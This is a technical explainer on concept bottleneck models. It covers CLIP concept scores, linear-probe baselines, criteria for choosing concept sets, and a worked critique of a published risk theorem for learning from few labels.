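# Choosing Concepts for Concept Bottleneck Models: Learning from Little Data and Holding Up Under Distribution Shift

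## Concept bottleneck models and the classifiers they are compared with

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two stages. The first stage takes an input, usually an image, and scores it on a list of properties that a person can name, such as "floppy ears" or "long, narrow snout". These properties are called concepts, and the list is the concept set. The second stage, the head, predicts the label using only the scores. Most people who build CBMs want interpretability, because anyone can read the scores and see what the prediction is based on. But the choice of concepts also affects accuracy. A property that no score reflects cannot influence the prediction, so a badly chosen set loses information the task needs. A well-chosen set might let a model learn from fewer labelled examples, or remain more accurate when new images differ from the training images. Ruiz Luyten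 and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, proposed a theory of which outcome to expect, based on two properties called expressiveness and model-aware inductive bias.

A model that tells cats from dogs might use four concepts: floppy ears; a long, narrow snout; sharp, pointy ears; and fine whiskers. For a photo of a dog on a lawn, the first stage might score these 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 (the numbers here are invented). A linear head multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of +1, +0.5, −1 and −0.5, the total is 0.9 + 0.35 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.95, and a positive total means "dog". If the first stage had confused the two kinds of ears and swapped their scores, the total would have been −0.65 and the answer "cat". Someone looking at the scores could spot the mistake and correct the two numbers to get the right answer, without retraining anything.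 The lawn doesn't affect the answer, provided the four scores measure what their names suggest.

The head is usually linear. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a table of more than 100 CBM papers. The head could also be something more complicated, such as a decision tree or a small neural network.

### From concept labels to text descriptions

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the standard formulation, f(g(x)), where g turns an input x into k concept scores and f turns those scores into a prediction. The idea was older. Researchers had used human-specified attributes to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels became more accurate than such models. Koh and colleagues note that bottleneck models had since been more popular for learning from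 a handful of examples, where shared concepts might carry over to unseen contexts.

Their version needed every training example to come with its label and the true value of every concept, though the model predicted the concepts itself at test time. One task, identifying bird species, used 11,788 photographs and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, or about 1.3 million concept labels. These labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote. They then compared three ways of training. The two stages can learn separately, each from the true concept values; the head can learn from the scores of an already trained first stage; or both stages can learn together to minimise a weighted sum of concept errors and label errors. Most of the CLIP-based models below use the second method, training the head after the concept stage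 is fixed.

Few datasets have concept labels of this kind. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed this by starting with a trained network and freezing the part that converts an image into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. They offered two methods for finding a concept such as "stripes" in the embedding. In the first, they take images with and without the concept from another dataset (50 pairs in their experiments), fit a linear boundary between the two groups, and keep the vector perpendicular to that boundary. The second uses only the word "stripes" and a model called CLIP, with no example images.

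In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image–text pairs. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that map into the same space. Training adjusts the encoders on batches of captioned images so that the embeddings of matching pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not. After training, the text encoder can produce a vector for almost any phrase, including phrases that no dataset has ever used as a label.

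Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the remaining manual work. They asked the language model GPT-3 for features of each class and used CLIP to estimate how strongly each feature appears in each training image. They then trained a projection layer to reproduce those estimates, so the underlying network need not be CLIP. "Label-free" refers only to the concepts, and the head still learns from ordinary class labels. The concept scores also contain errors, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats CLIP-generated concept labels as noisy stand-ins for human ones. Some versions, such as the one by Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, don't use CLIP, but it remains the usual tool.

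### A concept as a direction

The simplest CLIP-based score, and the one that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use, is the cosine similarity between the image and the text. If u is the embedding of the image and v is the embedding of the phrase "floppy ears", the concept score is

c(x) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator divides out the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

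If both vectors are first scaled to length one and called z (image) and w (concept), the score is their dot product w · z, which is the length of z's projection onto the line through w. Two images whose scaled embeddings differ only at right angles to w get the same score for floppy ears, however different they look. In this sense, a concept acts as a direction in the embedding. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how far a concept is present with almost the same quantity, the length of the image embedding's projection onto the concept vector. If the k concept vectors are the rows of a matrix C, the full list of scores is Cz.

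CLIP classifies images without any training examples by embedding a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" and taking its dot product with the image's embedding. As Radford and colleagues point out, the text encoder in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) likewise treats text embeddings as linear probes for concepts. A CBM applies such probes to parts and properties, and a trained head combines their outputs.

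Treating a concept as a direction is an approximation. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar concede that a direction cannot express hierarchy, such as the fact that every spaniel is a dog.

### The embedding classifier

If the scores come from the embedding, the obvious comparison is a classifier that uses the embedding directly, without concepts. When its head is linear, this classifier is called a linear probe. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute each training image's embedding once with a frozen encoder, store it with its label, and train a linear classifier on the stored embeddings. For ViT-B/32, the small version of CLIP that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use in their experiments, the embedding has 512 dimensions. A cat-or-dog head therefore has 512 weights to set, ignoring the constant, compared with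 four for the head in the example above.

If every dog is labelled +1 and every cat −1, least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared gaps between prediction and label over the training examples. With more than two classes, it fits one set of weights per class. Many linear probes use logistic regression instead, but least squares has an exact solution that is easy to analyse, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use it in both their theory and most of their experiments.

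Fitting 512 weights to thousands of examples normally gives one best solution, but fitting them to 20 examples gives infinitely many, because 20 equations, one per example, cannot determine 512 unknowns. These solutions generally form a 492-dimensional space, and all of them fit the training labels perfectly. The standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest of these weight vectors. Gradient descent on the squared error also converges to it when started from zero, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains.

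An example with two dimensions and one training image shows what the tie-breaker does. Suppose the image is a dog with embedding (0.6, 0.8). The weights (0, 1.25) and (0.6, 0.8) both give the required prediction of 1, but the tie-breaker picks the second because it is the shortest vector that does. It points in the same direction as the training embedding because minimum-norm weights are always a linear combination of the training embeddings. A new image whose embedding is orthogonal to all of them therefore gets a prediction of exactly zero. Twenty training photos confine the weights to a 20-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional embedding space, and if the difference between cats and dogs lies mostly outside that subspace, the classifier misses it.

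Ridge regression adds a penalty to the objective, a constant λ times the squared length of the weight vector. A larger λ pulls the weights towards zero and reduces how much they fit noise in a small sample. As λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution. People normally choose λ by cross-validation, which means holding back part of the training data and keeping the λ whose fitted model predicts that part best.

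Hastie and colleagues show that with noisy labels the expected error of minimum-norm least squares grows without bound as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions from either side. A 512-dimensional classifier without ridge should therefore be at its worst near 512 examples, and a CBM with 50 concepts would compare well with it there for reasons that have little to do with its concepts. They also show that when the data vary equally in all directions, well-tuned ridge beats the minimum-norm solution at every sample size, though this advantage can vanish when the true weights line up with the directions in which the data vary most. Beating an unpenalised probe is therefore weaker evidence for a CBM than beating a tuned ridge probe.

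### Risk, spurious features and shift

Comparing two classifiers at a given number of labelled examples, n, takes more than one training run of each, because a lucky draw of 20 photos can make either look better than it is. A method's risk at n is its expected error on new data, averaged over all possible training samples of size n. Sample efficiency describes how fast risk falls as n grows. The more sample-efficient of two methods reaches a given risk with fewer labels.

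That definition assumes that new data resemble the training data, which is often false. Suppose nearly all the cats in a training set are indoors and nearly all the dogs are outdoors. "Indoors" then predicts "cat" quite well in training, but it gives the wrong label for a dog in a kitchen. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model will be used on. CLIP embeddings represent settings as well as animals, so a head trained on the full embedding can rely on spurious features.

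Two kinds of distribution shift matter for CBMs. Both appear in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of shifted datasets, and in *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022), which sorts everyday photographs into thousands of sets by what else is in the picture.

The first kind of shift, subpopulation shift, is a change in group proportions. Training and test data contain the same groups (indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs, outdoor dogs) in different amounts, so the training data may include only a few indoor dogs. The second kind, which the literature calls domain generalisation, is a change to contexts that are absent from training. *HSFM* (2026) describes one such split of MetaShift, with 611 training photos of cats on sofas and beds, 512 of dogs with benches and bikes, and a test set in which all the animals are with shelves. When only the proportions change, the training data contain some counterexamples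 to the spurious rule, and collecting more data will supply more of them. With new contexts there may be no counterexamples, and collecting more photos of cats on sofas won't help.

### The information puzzle

It is odd that a CBM of this kind ever outperforms a classifier that uses the embedding directly. Its scores are computed from the embedding, so they can't contain anything about the image that the embedding lacks. This follows from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about what the signal represents.

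A well-known way around the inequality is to measure information relative to the predictors one is allowed to use, as *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) does. By that measure, processing can increase information. For example, an encrypted message contains the enemy's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can use them only after the message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features, which create no information but can make existing information more usable.

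For a linear head on cosine scores, even that escape is closed. The scores are Cz, and a head with weights a predicts a · (Cz), which is the same number as (Cᵀa) · z. Every such CBM is therefore itself a linear classifier on the scaled embedding, with a weight vector built by adding up concept directions. A linear probe on z could have chosen that vector too. Given unlimited data from the distribution it will face, the probe can do no worse than the CBM and will usually do better. (A decision tree is a different matter: it looks at one coordinate at a time, and one concept score may give it a cleaner split than any single entry of the embedding.)

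Any gain must then come from restricting what the head can fit. The probe's weight vector can be any vector in 512 dimensions, while the CBM's must lie in the concept span, the set of all linear combinations of its concept vectors. With four concepts, 20 labelled photos are more than enough to determine the weights by ordinary least squares.

Ridge also constrains the probe, but without regard to meaning. Its penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector, so it penalizes weight on "sofa" as much as the same weight on "floppy ears". A concept set adds outside knowledge, from the person or language model that wrote it, about which directions should matter. Radford and colleagues similarly note that, when learning from few examples, one image contains many visual concepts and does not determine which of them the label refers to, whereas a phrase can specify the concept directly.

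The same reasoning applies to spurious features. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one for ears and one for setting. In training, every dog is (+1, +1), with floppy ears and outdoors, and every cat is (−1, −1). Any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the minimum-norm solution gives each feature a weight of 0.5. An indoor dog is (+1, −1), so its prediction is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which favors neither dog nor cat. Adding more training photos of the same two kinds doesn't change the weights. A CBM whose only concept is ears must give ears a weight of 1, so it classifies the indoor dog correctly.

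A CBM whose only concept is the setting would call that dog a cat with full confidence. A set of concepts that spans the whole embedding space restricts nothing, whatever the concepts are called. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version of this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. If the embeddings of real images occupy only m dimensions, then under some further assumptions a head can reconstruct them from m random, meaningless projections and recover the original classifier. So a bottleneck is useful only if it rules out the right directions in the embedding space.

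## Deciding what counts as a good concept set

Since a bottleneck helps only if it rules out the right directions, anyone choosing concepts needs a test of whether a particular one belongs in the set. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar define such a test in terms of risk. They start by treating a concept as a membership function, c: X → [0, 1], which gives each input a number between 0 (not a member) and 1 (fully a member). The function can take values in between because everyday categories have blurred edges. People regard a sink, for example, as a borderline kitchen utensil. (Cosine scores run from −1 to 1, so they need shifting and rescaling to fit this definition exactly.)

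Plenty of useless functions also map images to [0, 1]. What makes one of them a concept, on this account, is that it improves predictions on some task that matters to people. A task consists of a source of labelled examples and a loss ℓ, which measures how bad a prediction is. The n-risk, which is the risk at n training examples, is then

R_n(f) = E[ℓ(f̂(x; D), y)]

where D is a random training sample of n examples, f̂ is the model trained on it, and (x, y) is a new example.

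### The two inequalities

Suppose someone already has a set C, possibly empty, and wants to add a concept c. Let f be the embedding classifier, f_C the CBM that uses C, and f_C∪{c} the CBM that uses the enlarged set. According to Definition 1 in the paper, C ∪ {c} is a concept set if there are whole numbers N0 ≤ N1 such that

R_n(f_C) > R_n(f_C∪{c}) for every n ≥ N0 (expressiveness)

R_n(f) > R_n(f_C∪{c}) for every n ≤ N1 (model-aware inductive bias)

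The first inequality requires the enlarged set to outperform the smaller one at every sample size from N0 upwards. The second requires it to outperform the unrestricted model at every sample size up to N1. If N0 is 30 and N1 is 400, for example, adding "fine whiskers" improves the CBM once there are 30 labelled photos, and the resulting CBM beats the embedding classifier until there are 400, so between 30 and 400 photos it beats both alternatives. The condition N0 ≤ N1 guarantees at least one sample size where this happens. If whiskers started to help only at 1,000 photos, the concept would fail, because by then the CBM would no longer beat the embedding classifier.

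The definition is stricter than it looks because the inequalities must hold for every n. With noisy labels and no ridge penalty, the error peak that Hastie and colleagues describe comes near 50 examples for a head with 50 concepts. A probe with 512 weights is still far from its own peak at that point, so the CBM might lose to the probe at 50 examples and beat it comfortably at 200. N1 would then have to be below 50, while N0 would probably be above 50, and a useful set would fail the definition. A well-tuned ridge penalty flattens the peak, so the same concepts can pass with one learning algorithm and fail with another.

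### Good for which task, and for which head?

A Dutch tilt is a shot with the camera tilted to unsettle the viewer. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use it as an example of a property that people with no interest in film never learn to notice. Knowing the camera's tilt doesn't help anyone tell cats from dogs, so no amount of data makes the enlarged set better, which means N0 is infinite and the concept fails. The concept might pass if the task were to guess which film frames come from thrillers.

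They also give an example in which two concept scores together determine the class exactly, but a linear head cannot use them. Suppose the scores, measured from their average, place all the cats on a circle of radius 1 and all the dogs on a circle of radius 2 around the same centre (the paper uses spheres). Each class is spread evenly around the centre, so no direction separates them, and the best linear head gives both scores a weight of zero. A decision tree can separate them with only four cuts, because the square from −1 to 1 on both scores contains the whole inner circle and no part of the outer one. Adding the second score to the first is therefore expressive for a tree but not for a linear head.

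Even when the head can represent the right rule, the learning algorithm may fail to find it. If a useful score varies only between 0.50 and 0.52, the head needs a very large weight for the score to affect its predictions much, and a strong ridge penalty prevents a weight that large.

### An information measure that needs no head

For cases where the head is unknown, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar suggest comparing the label probabilities with and without the new concept. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

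D_KL[P(Y | C, c) ‖ P(Y | C)] = Σ_y P(y | C, c) log [P(y | C, c) / P(y | C)]

A good concept should make this divergence much larger than zero. Suppose the existing concepts give a photo a 50% chance of showing a dog and a 50% chance of showing a cat, and seeing floppy ears raises the chance of a dog to 90%. The divergence is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

That is the value for a single photo, and judging the concept means averaging over all of them. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms. The average of −log P(y | C) is the conditional entropy H(Y | C), which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once C is known. The average of −log P(y | C, c) is H(Y | C, c). So the average divergence is

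H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, c) = I(Y; c | C)

which is the conditional mutual information between the label and the new concept, given the old ones.

This connects the criterion to earlier work on choosing input variables. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) distinguishes filters, which assess variables without reference to any predictor, from wrappers, which assess them by how useful they are to a given predictor. The KL criterion is a filter and Definition 1 is a wrapper. They can disagree because conditional mutual information is never negative, so adding a concept never makes a set worse under the KL criterion, but with 20 photos, fitting one more weight can easily raise the risk. The second score in the circles example also counts as useful under the KL criterion, whatever the head. The criterion measures how much a concept would lower the log loss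 of an ideal predictor with unlimited data, so it is a version of expressiveness that doesn't depend on the head, and it doesn't measure inductive bias.

It is also hard to estimate. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that a variable with four values and a label with three classes require 12 joint frequency counts. Conditioning on 20 yes-or-no concepts creates more than a million combinations, even without counting the label's classes. In practice, people have to fit some model of P(Y | C), which again requires choosing a head.

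In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) propose a score that needs no head and takes less compute. They standardise each concept's scores across the dataset, turn each image's scores into probabilities that add up to one, and compute the entropy of those probabilities. A low value means that a few concepts stand out. Concepts can stand out for reasons unrelated to the label, so a second version first averages the scores within each class. It still doesn't measure whether classes differ from one another. The same few concepts could stand out equally for two dog breeds, and both breeds would still improve the set's score.

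### Concepts that work only in pairs

Suppose a card is labelled "A" if it is red or round but not both, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Half the cards are red and, independently, half are round. The two concepts together determine the label, but knowing only that a card is red leaves the chance of an A at 50%, as does knowing only that it is round. Adding either concept to an empty concept set therefore doesn't lower the risk for any head, and with few examples it may raise the risk, because the head fits chance patterns.

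Definition 1 describes C as a "preexisting concept set, potentially void". If C must itself satisfy the definition, the pair can never qualify, because neither "red" nor "round" passes alone and so neither can serve as C when the other is added. On a looser reading, C can be any list, and the pair can pass with a decision tree, which splits on red and then on round and ends with four pure groups. But a procedure that keeps only concepts that help immediately never reaches the pair. A tree that stops when gains are small would also fail, because the first split brings no immediate gain.

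A linear head fails even with both concepts. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) lists XOR and counting among the problems that linear heads on concepts can't solve. One remedy is to add a third concept, "red and round". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the label equals red + round − 2 × (red and round), which is linear in the three concepts. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding products of this kind when variables might depend on one another. The third concept also helps a search that adds concepts one at a time. It improves the predictions by itself, because a card that is both red and round is never an A, and once it is in the set, "red" and "round" each improve them further.

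Current selection methods can also miss concepts that are informative only in combination. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts by each one's mutual information with the label, minus its overlap with the concepts already chosen. This criterion measures relevance one concept at a time, so it gives "round" a relevance of zero even after "red" has been chosen. At that point, I(Y; c | C) would be one bit for "round".

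The cancellation is exact only because half the cards are round. If 30% were round, "red" alone would predict 70% of labels correctly, and the search could begin. Natural concepts are rarely so evenly balanced, so a complete failure to start is probably uncommon. A more realistic problem is a pair of concepts that each have a signal too weak to detect with 20 examples.

### Order and redundancy

Whether a set passes can also depend on which concept is added last. Suppose the task is to separate cats from dogs, and the set consists of "floppy ears" and "Dutch tilt". The set can pass if ears come last, because adding ears to tilt lowers the risk, but it fails if tilt comes last, because adding tilt to ears does not. Testing every concept as if it had been added last would remove this ambiguity. It would also let the XOR pair pass when the head is a tree, because removing either concept ruins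 the predictions.

Definition 1 is designed to exclude redundant concepts. When Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 for concepts that identify dogs, it listed both "floppy ears" and "droopy ears". If the two phrases gave identical scores, whichever came second would add nothing. But phrases with the same meaning can have different scores. Guyon and Elisseeff give an example with two variables that carry the same signal, with class centres at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. One variable alone misclassifies about 16% of cases. If the errors are independent, averaging the two variables cuts this to about 8%. A second phrase for the same thing can therefore pass Definition 1 by cancelling some of the first one's noise. However, CLIP computes both scores from the same image embedding, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

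### The CBM assumption

The model in Definition 1 need not be a machine. For human concepts, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar take it to be the human model, so a concept qualifies if it helps people predict things. A CBM gives those same concepts to a different learner, usually a linear head. Their "CBM assumption" is that the concepts will help that learner too. They argue that a representation that suits one learner often suits others, and that most machine learning tasks are ones people care about and can do reasonably well. They accept that the two properties may not always transfer, so they want experiments to check the assumption.

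One could refute the assumption for a particular task by showing that a head given the true values of concepts people demonstrably use needs as many labelled examples as the embedding classifier. The values must be true because errors in CLIP's scores might otherwise explain the result. It would also count against the assumption if an equally large set of random words did just as well, since the CBM's advantage would then come from having few weights rather than from the meaning of the concepts.

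High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a concept set is good. Tapli and colleagues used only linear layers to build one CBM from random strings such as "yeoxs" and another from the vocabulary of Roman law. Both exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of everyday images. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) examined three CBM designs that learn concepts from vision-language models and found no strong correlation between prediction performance and concept quality. With enough concepts and data, a head can reconstruct much of what a linear probe does, so a fair test has to use small concept sets and few labels.

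### Incomplete concepts or the wrong head?

When a sensible set of concepts performs badly, the set may be missing something. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed a way to measure this, which they call completeness. They wanted to explain a trained network, so they looked for the best possible mapping from concept scores back to the network's internal activations and let the rest of the network make the prediction. The completeness score is

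η(C) = (best accuracy from the concept scores − a) / (accuracy of the full network − a)

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network gets 95% right, the concepts allow 77%, and guessing gives 50%, completeness is 27/45, or 0.6. In their experiments the mapping was a small neural network with 500 hidden units. The score can also describe a dataset instead of a network, with the true labels in place of the network's predictions.

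Completeness scores a whole set of concepts, so it doesn't depend on their order and can handle XOR. In Yeh and colleagues' example, the label is the XOR of m independent, evenly balanced concepts. Any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0, and all m have a completeness of 1. They divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each concept's contribution over every possible order, which gives each concept 1/m. For a single yes-or-no concept and two classes, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula that gives the best possible accuracy without training. With classes coded as +1 and −1, this accuracy is one half plus half the average absolute value of the mean prediction when the concept is present and when it is absent. For an XOR concept, the mean is zero in both cases, so the formula gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

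But completeness is measured with the best possible mapping, regardless of how many labels it takes to learn one. Adding a concept can't lower completeness, and a large set of random directions can be complete. Completeness is an upper bound on what the concepts could achieve, while Definition 1 measures how a given head performs at each sample size.

A simple head may perform well below that ceiling. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) deliberately created both kinds of fault. They trained heads on true concept values, which rules out errors in the scores. In one experiment they removed a large share of the concepts. In the other they kept the concepts but made the labels a non-linear function of them, and trained a linear head. Without either fault, accuracy was at least 0.999 on every dataset.

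| Dataset | Accuracy with concepts removed | Accuracy with non-linear labels and a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (synthetic table) | 0.786 | 0.687 |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 0.749 | 0.807 |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | 0.655 | 0.859 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.836 | not tested |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.840 | not tested |

Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which fault caused the drop. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible head does much better, the linear form was the problem, but if even very flexible heads do badly, the concepts are incomplete. This check needs plenty of labelled data, because a flexible head trained on 20 examples will do badly even if the concepts are complete.

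It also needs the right dataset. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the 112 bird attributes in CUB as complete because they predict the species perfectly, and cuts them to 22 to make an incomplete set. But Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so perfect prediction only shows that no two species share a list. A linear head can always separate distinct lists of zeros and ones by scoring how closely a bird matches each species' list. Testing on this version of CUB therefore can't show that a linear head is the wrong choice.

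Synthetic data avoid this problem. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate pictures of 7,680 robots with nine yes-or-no body parts and choose the rule that turns parts into labels. They can supply the true concept values in a table, which removes detection errors. They can also describe the feet with one concept or ten. When a model fails, they can tell whether the data or the architecture caused the failure.

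### Choosing the form of the head

If the linear head seems to be the problem, there are several alternatives. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes neural additive models, which pass each concept through its own small network and add the results. Such a head can separate the two circles, because it can square each score and add the squares to get the squared radius. It can't solve XOR, where the effect of "red" depends on whether the card is round.

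*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the kind of formula and how many formulas the head contains. A separate network, the selector, selects which formula to apply based on the input. The formulas can be linear, or a search algorithm can build them from operations that the user understands, such as addition and sine. No single form was best on every dataset. On pictures of a pendulum, the search recovered the true rule for the pendulum's horizontal position, 8 sin θ + 10. Mixtures of linear formulas did well on classification tasks with many concepts. Logical rules worked on small concept sets but had error rates near 100% on CUB and CIFAR-10, which have more than 100 concepts.

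De Santis and colleagues attribute those failures to rules that require every listed concept to be present, since one wrong score then makes the whole rule fail. Such errors add up quickly. In a Sudoku task by Skirzyński and colleagues, a board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct. If a model misjudges each one independently 1% of the time, it rejects about 24% of valid boards.

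Using several formulas also helped when concepts were missing, but the improvement may come from information bypassing the bottleneck. Two linear formulas can solve XOR if the selector picks "round" for cards that aren't red and "not round" for cards that are. The selector reads the image rather than the concept scores, so in the extreme case it could do all the classification itself by choosing between one formula that always outputs "cat" and another that always outputs "dog". De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box.

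A more flexible head also needs more labelled data. With ten yes-or-no concepts, a linear head learns 11 numbers, including the constant. A head that can represent any rule has to learn an answer for each of 1,024 combinations, and 200 labelled examples leave at least 824 of them unseen. A more flexible head makes more concepts expressive, but it tends to lower N1, the sample size up to which the CBM beats the embedding classifier.

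## Estimating how much labelled data a concept set saves

For a linear head, one can calculate N1 instead of guessing it, under some simplifying assumptions about the data. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar offer their Theorem 1 for this. It gives a CBM's risk in terms of the number of labelled examples n, the embedding dimension d, the number of concepts k and a quantity ε that measures what the concepts miss. But one step of the proof is wrong, and the resulting formula describes a different way of training the model. An older theorem about least squares gives the correct risk. It implies that a good concept set can save several times as many labels as Theorem 1 predicts, except when n is close to k.

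### The assumptions and the formula

Theorem 1 assumes that an image's label is a linear function of its embedding z, with no noise: y = w* · z. Training tries to find the vector w*. The theorem also assumes that there are at most d training examples and that the embeddings are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The proof further requires their distribution to stay the same after any rotation, as a standard Gaussian does. Both the CBM and the embedding classifier use least squares without a ridge penalty, and take the minimum-norm solution when many solutions fit.

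Under these assumptions, a model's expected squared error on new images is ‖w − w*‖², the squared distance between its weights w and the target weights w*.

A CBM can only reach weight vectors inside the concept span. The misspecification ε is the squared length of the part of w* that lies at right angles to that span:

ε = ‖w*C⊥‖²

where C⊥ is the projection onto everything outside the span. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.8 on the direction for floppy ears and 0.6 on a direction at right angles to it, for snout length. Its squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If the only concept is ears, ε is 0.36. Adding snout length brings ε down to 0, while adding "Dutch tilt", at right angles to both, leaves it at 0.36.

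With unlimited data, a CBM gets as close to w* as the span allows, so ε is also the risk that remains. In all the examples below, the target has a squared length of 1, so ε is the share of the target that the concepts miss.

Theorem 1 states that the CBM's risk is

R(f_C) = [1 − n(d − k) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] R(f) + n [1/d + (d − n) / ((d + 2)(d − 1))] ε

where R(f) = (1 − n/d)‖w*‖² is the risk of the embedding classifier. The first term is that risk with a discount, which is bigger when there are fewer concepts. The second term is a penalty for misspecification.

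### How the proof works

*Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2022) trains a second model on the outputs of a first, and the proof here follows the outline of its proof. It starts with the embedding classifier. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the n training embeddings, and let X† be its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix. Multiplying the labels by X† gives the minimum-norm weights. Since the labels are w*X, those weights are w*XX†, where P = XX† is the projection onto the subspace that the training embeddings span. The embedding classifier therefore learns only the part of the target in that subspace. A random n-dimensional subspace captures a fraction n/d of a fixed vector's squared length on average, which gives the risk of 1 − n/d. With 20 photos and 512 dimensions, the classifier captures about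 4% of the target.

A CBM fits its head to the scores CX, so the head's weights are w*X(CX)†. Multiplying by C turns them into weights on the embedding, w*X(CX)†C. At this point the proof replaces (CX)† with X†C†. The weights become w*PQ, where Q = C†C is the projection onto the concept span, and the difference from the target is

w*PQ − w* = −w*[(I − P)Q + (I − Q)]

The first piece lies inside the concept span and the second lies outside it, so their squared lengths add. The second piece contributes ε, and the first depends on the random training set through the average of (I − P)Q(I − P).

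That average is the technical core of the proof. Because the embeddings have no preferred direction, I − P projects onto a subspace of dimension d − n that is equally likely to point any way (mathematicians call this the Haar distribution). The average can only be a mixture of I and Q, because Q is the only fixed thing in the problem that distinguishes one direction from another. A lemma about fourth moments of random rotations supplies the two coefficients:

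(1 − n/d) · kn / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) for I

(1 − n/d) · [1 − dn / ((d − 1)(d + 2))] for Q

The lemma is correct. Substituting it, writing Q as I − C⊥ and collecting terms gives the formula in the theorem.

### Few labels do not guarantee a gain

Misspecification can matter even when data are scarce, because the penalty for it and the discount have the same factor n in front and shrink equally fast. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that it hardly matters in this case, because the coefficient of ε shrinks to zero with n. With d = 512, k = 50, ε = 0.2 and 5 examples, the discount lowers the risk by 0.0087 and the penalty raises it by 0.0039. With 25 examples, the discount is 0.042 and the penalty is 0.019. The discount is about 2.2 times the penalty in both cases. If ε were 0.6, the penalty would be larger than the discount in both cases, and the CBM would have the higher risk however few labels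 there were.

When n is small compared with d, the discount per example is about (d − k)/d² and the penalty per example about 2ε/d. The CBM therefore wins only if

ε / ‖w*‖² < (1 − k/d) / 2

The limit is 0.45 with 50 concepts and 0.30 with 200. Even a very small set has to capture more than half of the target's squared weight.

### The step that fails

For invertible matrices, the inverse of a product is the product of the inverses in reverse order. This rule holds for pseudoinverses only in special cases, such as when C has linearly independent columns and X has linearly independent rows. But C has d columns with only k entries each, so the columns can't be independent when k < d, and the rows of X can't be independent when n < d.

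A two-dimensional case is small enough to check by hand. Let the target be (1, 0) and let the only concept point the same way, so that ε = 0. The training set is one image with embedding (0.6, 0.8), whose label must be 0.6. Its concept score is also 0.6, so least squares on the score gives a weight of 1, which is exactly right for every possible image. The same happens with any training image whose score isn't zero, so the CBM's risk is 0. Theorem 1, with d = 2, k = 1 and n = 1, gives

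[1 − 1/(4 × 1)] × 1/2 = 3/8

The embedding classifier's risk is 1/2.

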